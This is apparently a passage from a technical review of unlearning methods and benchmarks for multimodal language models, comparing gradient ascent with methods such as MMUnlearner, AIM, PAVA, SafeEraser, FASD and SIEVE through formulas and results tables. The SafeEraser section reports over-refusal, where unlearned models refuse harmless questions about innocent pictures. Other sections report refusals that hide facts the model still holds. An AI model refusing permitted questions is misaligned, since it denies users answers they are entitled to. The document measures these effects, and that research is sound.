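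Wen and colleagues then tried to make the models unlearn the names. They found gradient ascent hard to tune and very damaging, so they retrained the models on wrong names instead and measured the drop in accuracy on the original ones. Crossing the way of learning with the way of unlearning gave four cases:

| Learned from | Unlearned with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | descriptions | similar relative drops on both kinds of question |
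| Images | images | similar relative drops on both kinds of question |
| Images | descriptions | accuracy fell mainly on descriptions and little on images |
| Descriptions | images | accuracy fell more on images than on descriptions |

In these experiments, unlearning reached both modalities only when it used the one in which the model had learned the fact.

This rule fits the safety results. LLaVA's language model learned about harmful subjects from text before it processed any pictures, so text-only unlearning should transfer to pictures better than the reverse, and Balaji and colleagues found that it did. The rule also partly fits the multiple-choice results on MLLMU-Bench. The model learned about the people in the benchmark from photos paired with questions and answers, and gradient ascent with photos also lowered accuracy on text questions.

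The rule does not fit the UNLINK-VL results. A model presumably learns most birthplaces and release dates from written text, since few captions mention them. Under the rule, text-only ascent should then carry over well to image questions, and ascent with pictures should carry over less well to text questions, but the opposite happened. Qwen3-VL's pretraining also included many pictures with text, so no one outside its developer can say exactly how it learned each fact. Even so, the rule would fit the results only if the model had learned most of these facts from pictures, which seems unlikely.

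The results on learning agree better with UNLINK-VL than the results on unlearning do. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on images changed the answers to text questions more than training on text changed the answers to image questions. Gradient ascent in UNLINK-VL showed the same asymmetry, so updates computed from images may generally have more effect across modalities. The safety results are an exception, perhaps because harmful requests don't depend on recognising a particular person.

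A direct test would teach a model some facts from pictures and others from text, then apply gradient ascent in each modality and compare the damage at equal levels of forgetting. Wen and colleagues used nearly this design, but they retrained the model on wrong names instead because of the damage ascent caused. Retraining on a wrong name also gives the model a specific new answer, which ascent does not, so the two methods may transfer differently.

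## Comparisons of modified methods: how much damage can be avoided

A modified method can do less damage to retained knowledge than plain gradient ascent without being a better way to forget. It may do less damage because it also trains on retained examples, which plain ascent does not use. Comparing it with gradient difference, which uses retained examples without the modification, helps control for this. It may also do less damage because it changes the model less. Ruling this out requires showing that the modified method forgets at least as much as plain ascent while doing less damage. Few published comparisons pass both checks.

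### MMUnlearner: ascent on selected weights

Huo and colleagues gave unlearning a narrower goal. After unlearning Lena Forsberg, the model should no longer connect her face with her job, but it should still answer when someone types "What is Lena Forsberg's job?" That would help a person who doesn't want strangers to identify her from a snapshot, but it would not satisfy a request to delete her data, because anyone who knows her name can still get the facts from the model.

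Their method, MMUnlearner, is gradient difference with a mask on the ascent part. The mask blocks ascent on weights that matter more to preserved knowledge than to the forget set. It measures importance by the squared derivative of the loss, which approximates the Fisher information, an estimate of how much the model's predictions change when a weight moves. Let $g_{F,i}$ be the derivative of the forget loss with respect to weight $i$, and $g_{P,i}$ the derivative of the loss on a preserved set. The mask and the update are

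$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g_{F,i}^2 \,/\, g_{P,i}^2 \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(m \odot g_F - g_R),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $g_R$ is the gradient on the retain set. A weight with derivatives of 0.2 on the forget set and 0.1 on the preserved set has a ratio of 4, so ascent may move it. With derivatives of 0.1 and 0.3 the ratio is 0.11, and only ordinary training on the retain set can change that weight. The preserved set contains questions about retained people and also text questions about the people to be forgotten.

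The rule implies a modest guarantee. On every selected weight $|g_{P,i}| \le |g_{F,i}|$, so for a small ascent step

$$\eta\sum_i m_i\, g_{P,i}\, g_{F,i} \;\le\; \eta\sum_i m_i\, g_{F,i}^2 .$$

The left side is the rise in the preserved loss and the right side is the rise in the forget loss, so the step cannot raise the preserved loss more than the forget loss, a limit that plain ascent lacks. The limit holds only near the starting weights, and only for the average loss. If moving a weight would help one retained fact and harm another equally, the two derivatives cancel and the weight passes the test.

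The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, in per cent. Under the narrower goal, only the first column of scores should fall.

| Model | Method | Forgotten people: image | Forgotten people: text | Retained people: image | Retained people: text | Celebrities: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | before unlearning | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 37.5 | 47.4 |
| | plain ascent | 43.2 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
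| | gradient difference | 40.0 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 31.5 | 46.6 |
| | MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | before unlearning | 55.2 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 77.3 |
| | plain ascent | 50.4 | 46.7 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 74.4 |
| | gradient difference | 54.4 | 52.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 74.5 |
| | MMUnlearner | 44.0 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 75.3 |

With the same learning rate and number of passes, MMUnlearner forgot more than gradient difference on both models and did about the same damage or less. Retain data alone therefore can't explain the gain, and neither can a lower learning rate or fewer passes. However, MMUnlearner's mask draws on text questions about the forgotten people, which gradient difference doesn't use. It is also unclear why blocking part of the ascent update, as the mask does, should increase forgetting.

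An ablation gives reason to doubt the text scores. When Huo and colleagues trained only the image encoder, accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people fell from 38.4% to 33.0%, even though text questions never pass through that encoder. Unless other weights changed or the test included pictures, the evaluation must vary by about five points, which is nearly as large as the loss of text knowledge that plain ascent appears to cause in LLaVA. On *CLEAR*, the difference is too large for that explanation. LLaVA's ROUGE-L on text questions about the forgotten authors fell from 0.367 to 0.348 with MMUnlearner and to 0.153 with plain ascent, though Huo and colleagues themselves distrust results on that benchmark.

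The advantage did not hold in a later test. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen et al., 2026) tested MMUnlearner on two models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the forgotten people rose from 61.7% to 64.2%. On LLaVA, that accuracy fell by only 3 points, while ROUGE-L for retained people dropped from 0.497 to 0.330.

### Image encoder or language model

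*AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the image encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. The released weights, Lee's *LLaVA-1.5-7B unlearning checkpoints*, therefore replace only the encoder.

AIM does not use ascent. It begins by learning a single pattern of pixel changes that, when added to the photos of the people to be forgotten, makes the unmodified model answer "I don't know". It then trains the encoder to produce the same vectors from the original photos. Each update is

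$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\tilde F_{\text{all}} - \tilde F_{\text{forget}}\big)^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the distance to those target vectors. The two $\tilde F$ terms are Fisher matrices, computed from everyone's photos and from the forgotten people's photos. Their difference represents the retained people, and multiplying by its inverse shortens steps in directions that would alter the vectors for their faces.

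The deletion run needs no retained photos, but only because the developer processed all of them after fine-tuning and saved the result. AIM's advantage over methods that use no retained information therefore comes partly from those photos, which it uses in compressed form.

In a pilot experiment, a pixel pattern trained on four questions about identity made LLaVA refuse all the other identity questions about the same photos. It also made the model refuse 10% of questions about visible things, such as whether the person wears glasses, and only 63% of the answers to those questions kept their meaning. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 85% of identity questions, and 85% of its answers about visible things kept their meaning. The pilot allowed pixel changes of any size, whereas the full method penalises large ones. Lee and colleagues report that the full method preserves knowledge of retained people and celebrities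 about as well as methods that train on retained examples.

Freezing the language model guarantees that text-only answers stay the same, including those about the people to be forgotten.

Researchers disagree about whether the encoder is the right place to intervene. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) also work on the encoder in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They argue that changing the language model leaves the visual representation intact and often makes the model report objects that aren't in the picture. But in the ablation by Huo and colleagues, training only the encoder lowered accuracy on image questions about celebrities from 47.4% to 38.3%, while training the language model and projector lowered it to 46.5%.

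*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which the five AIM researchers published the same month as AIM, makes a different recommendation. It compares the weights that matter for questions about a person's identity with those that matter for questions about hair or clothing. The two sets overlap most in the image encoder and projector, and least in the language model's MLPs, the feed-forward part of each layer. AIM's evidence that identity and perception are separable comes from the language model's last layer, so it does not show that the encoder can lose one without the other.

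In another experiment, Ko and colleagues located the facts more directly by copying weights from a LLaVA that could answer questions about the invented people into one that couldn't. Copying only the MLPs restored about 80% of what copying both the MLPs and the attention weights restored, while copying only the attention weights restored 58%. When they swapped the photo in a question and then restored the original activations one component at a time, information about a face had its strongest effect in the MLPs of layers 7 to 12. Information about a typed name had its strongest effect in layers 0 to 5.

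Their method, PAVA, applies NPO only to the MLP layers that matter most for faces. It also trains the model to repeat its earlier answers about visible details in the same photos, so it doesn't need data about other people. In the table, "correct" is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini judged to reveal the true fact.

| Model | Method | Forgotten people: correct | Forgotten people: blanks | Retained people: correct | Retained people: blanks |
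|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | before unlearning | 72.0 | 76.0 | 71.1 | 74.2 |
| | plain ascent | 36.0 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| | NPO | 54.0 | 62.0 | 61.2 | 66.1 |
| | PAVA | 46.0 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| | gradient difference | 44.0 | 34.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | before unlearning | 84.0 | 74.0 | 83.4 | 74.0 |
| | plain ascent | 40.0 | 42.0 | 61.2 | 58.1 |
| | NPO | 60.0 | 60.0 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
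| | PAVA | 36.0 | 34.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| | gradient difference | 54.0 | 24.0 | 87.9 | 67.2 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, PAVA forgot more than plain ascent and preserved more. It did not train on any retained people, so this gain seems to come from the method. On LLaVA, PAVA forgot less than plain ascent, so weaker unlearning could explain any better preservation, and gradient difference beat it on all four measures. Since names and faces act through different layers, a version aimed at faces may also leave the facts accessible by name. Ko and colleagues use a separate version for names.

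### VL-Eraser's test of plain ascent

Choosing between these components depends on what ascent does when it appears to work. *VL-Eraser* (2026) asks whether it erases a fact or only breaks the connection between the picture and the language model. The experiment runs plain ascent on MLLMU-Bench and measures forgetting after each pass as

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{score after unlearning}}{\text{score before unlearning}}.$$

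Two further tests can show whether the unlearned model still holds the facts. The first is to question it about the forgotten people in text alone. The second is to put the original projector back into the model and repeat the image questions. If the answers return, gradient ascent had changed how the projector converts images into input for the language model, without removing the facts.

*VL-Eraser* concludes that conventional methods tend to disrupt the alignment between pictures and text, which leaves forgetting incomplete. This fits the FIUBench result in which training the projector alone was enough to suppress private answers about faces. But the experiment used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in most MLLMU-Bench runs, to prevent collapse. The result therefore applies to mild ascent, and stronger ascent could erase the target facts from the language model but also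 destroy others. Forget quality also needs careful interpretation on multiple-choice questions, where a model that falls from 50% to chance (25%) scores only 0.5.

The proposed alternative avoids ascent. It first concentrates the unwanted knowledge in small added matrices by ordinary training, then subtracts them from the model.

### SafeEraser and refusals of harmless questions

Unlearning harmful answers can cause damage to a model that questions about retained people would not reveal. *SAFEERASER* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,000 images and 28,800 questions on subjects such as weapons and hate speech. LLaVA-1.5-7B generated the harmful answers in the forget set, so they are answers the model would actually give.

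Many of the harmful questions are harmful only because of their picture. "Describe the step-by-step method to counterfeit the object" depends on what the object is, and a question about how to carry out "this activity" could be about a burglary or a picnic. After unlearning, models often failed to answer these questions even when the picture was innocent. Chen, Deng and colleagues call this over-forgetting and measure it with the safe answer refusal rate (SARR), the share of these questions paired with innocent pictures that the model refuses to answer.

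Their remedy, Prompt Decouple loss, adds ordinary training on innocent pictures with questions from the forget set, using the original model's answers as targets. With gradient difference, the total loss is

$$-\alpha L_F + \beta L_R + \gamma L_{PD},$$

where $L_{PD}$ is the loss on the added pairs. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B follow, in per cent except for the graded answers, which GPT-4o scored out of 100. "PO" is refusal training combined with ordinary training on the retain set, without ascent.

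| Method | Harmful answers to new questions | Refusals of those questions | Graded answers on retain set | General benchmarks | SARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.5 | 10.4 | – | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Plain ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 |
| Plain ascent + Prompt Decouple | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 28.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 26.1 | 100.0 |
| Gradient difference + Prompt Decouple | 0.5 | 0.4 | 82.8 | 50.7 | 28.0 |
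| PO | 0.1 | 100.0 | 85.4 | 63.7 | 100.0 |
| PO + Prompt Decouple | 0.2 | 99.7 | 86.2 | 64.4 | 30.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a 79.5% reduction in SARR, but the reductions in its main results are all smaller, ranging from 66.3 to 72.7 percentage points across four methods and two sizes of LLaVA. Because SARR started at or near 100%, the relative reductions are similar, at 67% to 73%, with an average of about 70%.

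SARR also can't be measuring refusals alone. After plain ascent, the model refused none of the harmful questions but supposedly refused all the harmless ones. Chen, Deng and colleagues observe that ascent-based methods produced meaningless answers to harmful questions, so the score probably counts meaningless output as refusal. Only PO clearly taught the model to refuse. Adding the new loss to plain ascent cut SARR to 28.5%, but the model had learned to respond to only one type of question and was otherwise broken, still scoring 2 out of 100 on the retain set.

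The fall in SARR is unsurprising, because this loss trains on the same kind of pair that SARR tests. The gain on general benchmarks would be better evidence for the method, but part of it may come from weaker ascent. The main results with the new loss match the setting in which the ascent weight $\alpha$ is 0.5, whereas the formula for gradient difference alone gives ascent a weight of 1. When Chen, Deng and colleagues kept the new loss and raised $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1, the score on a science benchmark fell from 48.7 to 31.4, though SARR rose only from 28.0 to 31.5. The model collapsed when they raised $\alpha$ to 1.5.

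All these runs used seven passes at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the usual rate on MLLMU-Bench, although most methods had almost eliminated harmful answers after two passes. The five unnecessary passes may have caused some of the severe damage under gradient difference.

### Separating forgetting from refusal

A refusal does not show whether the model still has the fact, so Chen, Wen and colleagues made models choose one of four options, with refusal not allowed. When they instructed Qwen3-VL-8B to answer "I don't know", before any unlearning, it got 0% on the ordinary test but still chose the right answer 43% of the time on the forced-choice test, compared with 64% without the instruction. Cai and colleagues noticed a related weakness in some methods, which taught the model to evade questions and failed once the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer.

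The FASD method trains forgetting and refusal separately. For forgetting, an NPO-style penalty lowers the probability of only the private words in the answer. For refusal, the model generates its own replies, and a frozen copy of it supplies target probabilities for each word. The copy is prompted to respond as if it knew nothing about the person. FASD also removes the private words from the copy's predictions, because the copy might otherwise complete a half-written name. For retained people, the copy is given the correct answer instead.

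| Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy in per cent | Ordinary test | Forced choice | Retained people | Refusals about retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7 | 64.2 | 59.8 | – |
| FASD | 5.0 | 15.8 | 62.3 | 1.2 |
| without the penalty on private words | 42.5 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| without refusal training | 53.3 | 58.3 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| without retain training | 3.3 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 100.0 |

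Chen, Wen and colleagues attribute the loss of knowledge to the penalty on private words. Their ablation does not clearly support this, because the penalty without refusal training lowered forced-choice accuracy by only 6 points, less than refusal training without the penalty did. Accuracy fell below chance only when the two were combined. To check whether the model was avoiding the right option, they moved each answer through all four positions, and accuracy averaged 27.7%, close to chance.

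Milder unlearning can't explain this result, since the run made 9,525 updates. The run also used four retained examples for every forgotten one. Without them, the model refused every question about retained people, so retain data clearly matters.

The forgetting is also less complete than the forced-choice test suggests. With new photos and reworded questions about the same people, FASD still scored 40.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B, down from 60.8%, and 35.8% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, down from 41.7%. The forced-choice test would not have detected this remaining knowledge because it used the original forget questions.

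The paper also reports two conflicting results for plain ascent on 25 people with Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on retained people after unlearning is 46.2% in the main comparison but 22.6% in the comparison across forget-set sizes, where the model's written answers also have almost no overlap with the correct ones. Most other methods have matching figures in both comparisons, so the researchers probably used two different ascent runs. A new method would look moderately better than plain ascent if compared with the first run, but vastly better if compared with the second.

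### SIEVE: forgetting some facts about a person

*SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) divides the facts about each person in MLLMU-Bench into those to forget and those to keep, as when someone asks a company to delete her medical history but not her hobbies. The model must forget birthplace, occupation, date of birth, salary, residence and medical information, and keep name, education, hobbies, pets and other details. The same photo can therefore appear in both the forget set and the retain set. *PPU-Bench* (2026) sets a similar partial unlearning task with real-world data.

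SIEVE intervenes in attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the input. Attention computes a weighted sum $PV$, where the weights $P$ determine how much each position contributes and the value vectors $V$ are what it contributes. For forget examples, SIEVE combines gradient ascent with a penalty that pushes $V$ towards zero. For retain examples, it combines ordinary training with a penalty for moving $V$ away from its values in the original model. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on image questions.

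| Method | Facts to forget: multiple choice | Facts to forget: new photos and wordings | Facts to keep: multiple choice | Facts to keep: blanks | Celebrities: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69.7 | 50.2 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Gradient difference | 45.5 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 12.6 | 22.3 |
| SIEVE | 20.1 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| without ascent | 64.4 | 46.2 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 41.3 |
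| without pushing $V$ to zero | 57.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 17.7 | 34.8 |
| without matching $V$ on retain examples | 15.3 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 8.3 | 10.1 |

Goh and colleagues did not test plain ascent, but they compared SIEVE with gradient difference, which also uses retain data. SIEVE removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest, so its gain comes from what it does to $V$. The penalty that keeps $V$ stable on retain examples is essential, because without it the model's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

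As with FASD, the forgetting hardly extended to new photos and wordings on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell by only 6 points. It extended further on fill-in-the-blank questions, with accuracy falling from 21.3% to 9.7%. The table also doesn't show some of the damage. On LLaVA, ROUGE-L for text questions about the facts to keep dropped by a third, from 0.625 to 0.418, though multiple-choice accuracy on such questions barely changed. Qwen2-VL lost almost half its correct fill-in-the-blank answers to image questions about those facts.

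The way the facts are divided makes the task easier than a real unlearning request. The forget set has 3,000 training questions, which matches six facts for each of 500 people, so the model apparently never had to forget one person's occupation while keeping another's. In one example, the model replaced "architect" with "marine biologist", making a new false statement about the person's occupation.

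### The case for constrained ascent and the case for abandoning it

The results from Ko and colleagues make the best case for keeping ascent. Gradient difference removed 55% of LLaVA's correct fill-in-the-blank answers about forgotten people and 11% of those about retained people. On Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 68% and 9%. ROUGE-L for celebrities, who were not part of the training, fell by only 11% and 5% respectively. This agrees with GEMMU, where gradient difference ranked first or second once researchers tuned each method separately. In SIEVE, forgetting nearly disappeared without ascent, which suggests that ascent can be necessary. A developer with representative retained examples, a learning rate tuned for the particular model and a test on unseen people could reasonably use ascent. Limiting it to the private words would probably reduce the damage further.

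One reason to abandon gradient ascent is that the constraints provide most of the protection for retained knowledge. Developers who have retained examples can train on them without using ascent. In SafeEraser, refusal training blocked harmful answers at least as well as gradient difference and preserved almost all of the model's general ability. Developers without retained examples would do better with NPO limited to selected layers, at least on Qwen2.5-VL. Plain ascent is also unpredictable, since two runs from the same paper left one model damaged and the other ruined.

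That argument is convincing for plain ascent, and for harmful content it probably extends to gradient difference as well. It is weaker for private facts, because refusal training alone leaves much of the knowledge in place. But after unlearning with either FASD or SIEVE, LLaVA still answered many multiple-choice questions correctly when the photo and wording were new, so a developer may accept some damage to other knowledge without getting the deletion meant to justify it.

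## Audits of the benchmarks: whether the scores measure forgetting

A drop in a model's score on the forget set is weak evidence of forgetting if the model never learned the facts or if the scoring program misreads its answers. Even a valid score must be compared with a target, and zero can be too low a target. Several papers from 2026 check these assumptions, and some also report experiments with gradient ascent on facts the models had demonstrably learned.

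### Whether the models had learned the facts

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench and found that it had barely learned the invented people's names. They showed it photos of 20 people from each benchmark, started the answer with "The name of the person in the image is", and measured the probability of the correct name. The average probability per token was about 4% for FIUBench and 10% for MLLMU-Bench, and clearly higher for 20 public figures whom LLaVA already knew. Kwon and colleagues also disrupted the model's internal activations and restored them layer by layer to find where it retrieves a name. They found distinct layers for the public figures but hardly any for the people in FIUBench.

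This doesn't show that models can't learn the FIUBench facts. Ma and colleagues' retain-only model reached a ROUGE-L of 93.7 on the people it had been taught. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same benchmark. Their model gave the correct detail for 55.9% of the forget questions, against 7.6% for a model trained without them. How much a model learns evidently depends on the model, the training settings and the form of the question.

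Kwon and colleagues looked for causes by training separate models on 20 to 200 questions about a single person. Models trained on more questions recalled exact details better, although uncertainty rose sharply at 180 questions, which they attribute to overfitting. In a second experiment, they varied the share of questions that state the person's name. When a question shows only a photo, the model must recognise the person and then recall the fact. The model learned both kinds of question best when 70% of them stated the name.

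ReMem is a new benchmark built on these findings. It has only 20 invented people, but each has 100 images and 100 training questions, plus test questions with new wordings and image layouts. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the correct detail in 91.5% of its answers to the training questions and 81.3% to the test questions. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 96.4% and 88.0%.

### Gradient ascent on facts the model knew

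In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also made sure their models learned the facts before unlearning. Their benchmark, IDUnlearn-Bench, has 60 invented people with about 24 images and 167 training questions each. After fine-tuning, the Qwen3-VL models answered over 98% of direct questions correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct details after plain gradient ascent on four of the 20 people in ReMem or five of the 60 in IDUnlearn-Bench. The ReMem figures are for questions that state the person's name.

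| Benchmark | Model | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMem | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.1 | 56.7 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.0 | 68.3 |
| IDUnlearn-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.8 | 66.5 |
| | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 58.1 | 90.5 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.9 | 99.4 |

On ReMem, the smaller LLaVA lost roughly 64 points on the forgotten people and 35 on the retained ones. Plain ascent was therefore more selective than on MLLMU-Bench, where Liu and colleagues measured nearly equal losses, but the model still lost more than a third of its correct answers about the retained people. ROUGE-L did not reflect most of this damage, staying at 89.1 for the retained people. The MMBench score fell only from 71.3 to 69.6.

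Gradient difference did much better than plain ascent on ReMem. The smaller model gave 28.6% of the details it was meant to forget, about the same as after plain ascent, and 74.6% of those it was meant to retain. Part of that advantage comes from rehearsal, since the retained questions in this test come from the training data. KL minimisation produced the same two percentages as plain ascent.

The IDUnlearn-Bench results range from almost no effect to heavy damage. Sun and colleagues attribute this range to differences between the models. But they used one learning rate and one pass for every model, so some runs may simply have stopped at an earlier stage of the same process. Chew and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning each method separately. Llama 3.2 Vision gave the most selective result in IDUnlearn-Bench, although it had collapsed under gradient ascent in FIUBench.

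Direct questions can also miss part of what a model knows about a person. After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen3-VL-2B gave 44.8% of the details about the people it was trained to forget, down from 98.6%. But its score on questions about those people's relationships to others fell only from 77.8% to 73.3%.

One of the benchmark's tests was useless for LLaVA. The task is to judge whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person, and the correct answer is always "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to all 480 questions before it had learned anything about these people, so Sun and colleagues exclude the test from their conclusions about LLaVA. The same tendency to answer "yes" may have distorted scores on MMUBench's yes-or-no questions about Donald Trump.

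Kwon and colleagues propose another measure, Exposure, which ranks the true answer among all the dataset's values for that attribute, such as every job, by the probability the model assigns to each. It does not depend on what the model writes. The score is 100 if the true answer ranks first and 0 if it ranks last. After plain ascent, it was between 50 and 56 on both sizes of LLaVA. They treat lower scores as better and regard similar scores after NPO as a warning that the knowledge is only masked. However, a model that had never seen the fact would on average rank the true answer in the middle, so 50 is a better target than 0.

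### A gate before any score counts

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, make proof of learning a condition for interpreting any result. They train one model on all the data and a second on the retain set alone. Write $A_F$ and $A_R$ for accuracy on the forget and retain sets. The experiment may proceed only if

$$A_F^{\text{all}} - A_F^{\text{retain-only}} \ge 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad |A_R^{\text{all}} - A_R^{\text{retain-only}}| \le 0.03,$$

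and if no forget question has a duplicate in the retain set. The first condition measures what the model learned from the forget set itself, leaving out what it could guess or already knew. On questions from MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 99% on the forget set and the retain-only model 81%, so this setting passed.

MLLMU-Bench failed the audit because the gap between its two reference models was too small. The model trained on everything answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retain-only model answered 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points. The minimum gap is a matter of choice, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark would have passed if they had set it at 12 points. Their better reason for excluding the benchmark is that every result between no forgetting and ideal forgetting lies within those 12.7 points. With 100 questions, chance alone could account for many of the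 differences between methods.

The failure has more to do with their training run than with the benchmark. When they trained on a smaller set of profiles, for twice as many passes and at ten times the learning rate, the model named 62% of the people in the forget set, while the retain-only model named none. Liu and colleagues' LLaVA would probably have passed if tested with multiple-choice questions, since before unlearning it scored about twice as high on them as a LLaVA that had not seen the profiles.

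MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so after a random split, about half the forget questions also appear in the retain set. One lenient scoring rule gave an untrained model a score of 87% when the prompt omitted the answer options, and 84% when the researchers marked a wrong letter as correct. Two coding errors, training for a single pass and computing the loss on the prompt as well as the answer, prevented nearly all the learning without producing an error message.

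In the settings that passed, Khan and colleagues applied six methods, including plain gradient ascent, at three learning rates. This produced 234 unlearned models, all from the LLaVA family. They measured each one's distance from the retain-only model as

$$D = |A_F - A_F^{\text{retain-only}}| + |A_R - A_R^{\text{retain-only}}|.$$

At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁵, most methods barely changed the model. At 10⁻⁴, plain ascent, gradient difference and NPO all pushed forget accuracy far below that of the retain-only model, and retain accuracy fell with it. Across all six methods, 64 models ended with retain accuracy below 70%, which Khan and colleagues count as collapse. Among these, lower forget accuracy almost always meant a greater distance from the retain-only model, whereas among the other 170 it tended to mean a smaller one. The usual rule that lower forget scores are better therefore holds only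 for models that have not collapsed, and a results table that omits retain accuracy can rank the methods in reverse order.

### Whether the side effects fall unevenly

Most benchmarks spread the forget set evenly over the invented people, but real deletion requests may come mainly from one part of the population. FAIRGET, a benchmark by Orsingher and colleagues, has 4,000 invented people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 40,000 images and about 225,000 questions and answers. Training and unlearning use half of these people, and the model first sees the other half in the fairness test.

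In the main experiments, the model unlearns half the data about a single group, such as men with right-wing views. It then has to guess the politics of the unseen people from their photos. The bias score is

$$\big|P(\text{guess right-wing}\mid\text{man}) - P(\text{guess right-wing}\mid\text{not a man})\big|,$$

in percentage points, and zero means that the guesses don't depend on gender. The table gives results for plain gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last two columns are the percentages of correct details before and after unlearning.

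| Group in the forget set | Bias before | Bias after ascent | Bias after retraining | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with right-wing views | 4.3 | 1.2 | 30.4 | 74.9 → 63.1 | 67.2 → 57.5 |
| Adults with low net worth | 4.4 | 7.2 | 17.7 | 74.6 → 51.4 | 67.2 → 46.8 |
| Single Asian people | 4.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 67.8 → 53.7 | 68.0 → 58.6 |
| Tall women | 7.0 | 5.6 | 14.9 | 68.0 → 63.8 | 68.0 → 62.3 |

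Another table in the paper swaps the original and retrained models' results between the first two groups, so it is unclear which group had the bias of 30.4. Either way, gradient ascent raised the bias for two groups and lowered it for two, while retraining raised it for all four. Retraining does this because deleting half of the right-wing men leaves data in which men are less often right-wing, and the new model learns that pattern.

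The small changes under gradient ascent are weak evidence that the method is fair, because the model kept most of the targeted facts. After unlearning facts about right-wing men, it still gave 63% of the details in the forget set, compared with 17% for the retrained model. When Orsingher and colleagues varied the share of single Asian people to be forgotten from 10% to 90%, the bias after gradient ascent stayed between 8.0 and 9.9, about twice its original level. On a second model, Idefics3-8B, unlearning half of that group lowered the bias from 9.1 to 6.9.

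The score also measures guesses about strangers, so it does not show whether the model forgets more facts about the right-wing men in the retain set than about the other people. It might, according to the gradient argument, because these men's training examples most closely resemble the forgotten ones. The retain score does not show this either, because it averages over everyone.

### Retraining as the standard

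Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should be reserved for methods that meet the retraining standard for a precisely specified forget set. Let $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ be the distribution of models that an unlearning method produces, given the randomness of training, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ the distribution from retraining on the retain set. A method achieves approximate unlearning if

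$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for a stated distance and tolerance $\tau$. The distance may compare the models' weights or their behaviour. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, because these methods make chosen answers less likely without any guarantee that the result resembles a retrained model.

Under this definition, a collapsed model has not unlearned anything, because it behaves very differently from a retrained model. In Khan and colleagues' MMBench setting, LLaVA's distance from the retain-only model is 0.19 before unlearning. A model that answered every question wrongly would have a perfect forget accuracy of zero, but its distance would be 1.77, much further from the goal than LLaVA was before unlearning.

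Yoon and colleagues answer several objections to using a retrained model as the standard for unlearning. One is that a company may only need its model to stay silent on a topic such as weapons. Yoon and colleagues agree that this aim is useful but want it to have another name and its own tests. Another is that retraining a large model may be impossible, in which case they ask researchers to state and justify a substitute. The hardest objection is that a retrained model may be undesirable. It may invent answers or still know a deleted fact from another document, and FAIRGET adds that it may be more biased. Yoon and colleagues reply that these are questions of policy, separate from whether the data's influence is gone. Their reply is consistent, but it means that a developer could meet the standard and still have good reason not to release the model. Orsingher and colleagues depart from the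 standard on bias, since their ideal model matches the retrained one in forgetting and retention but has no bias.

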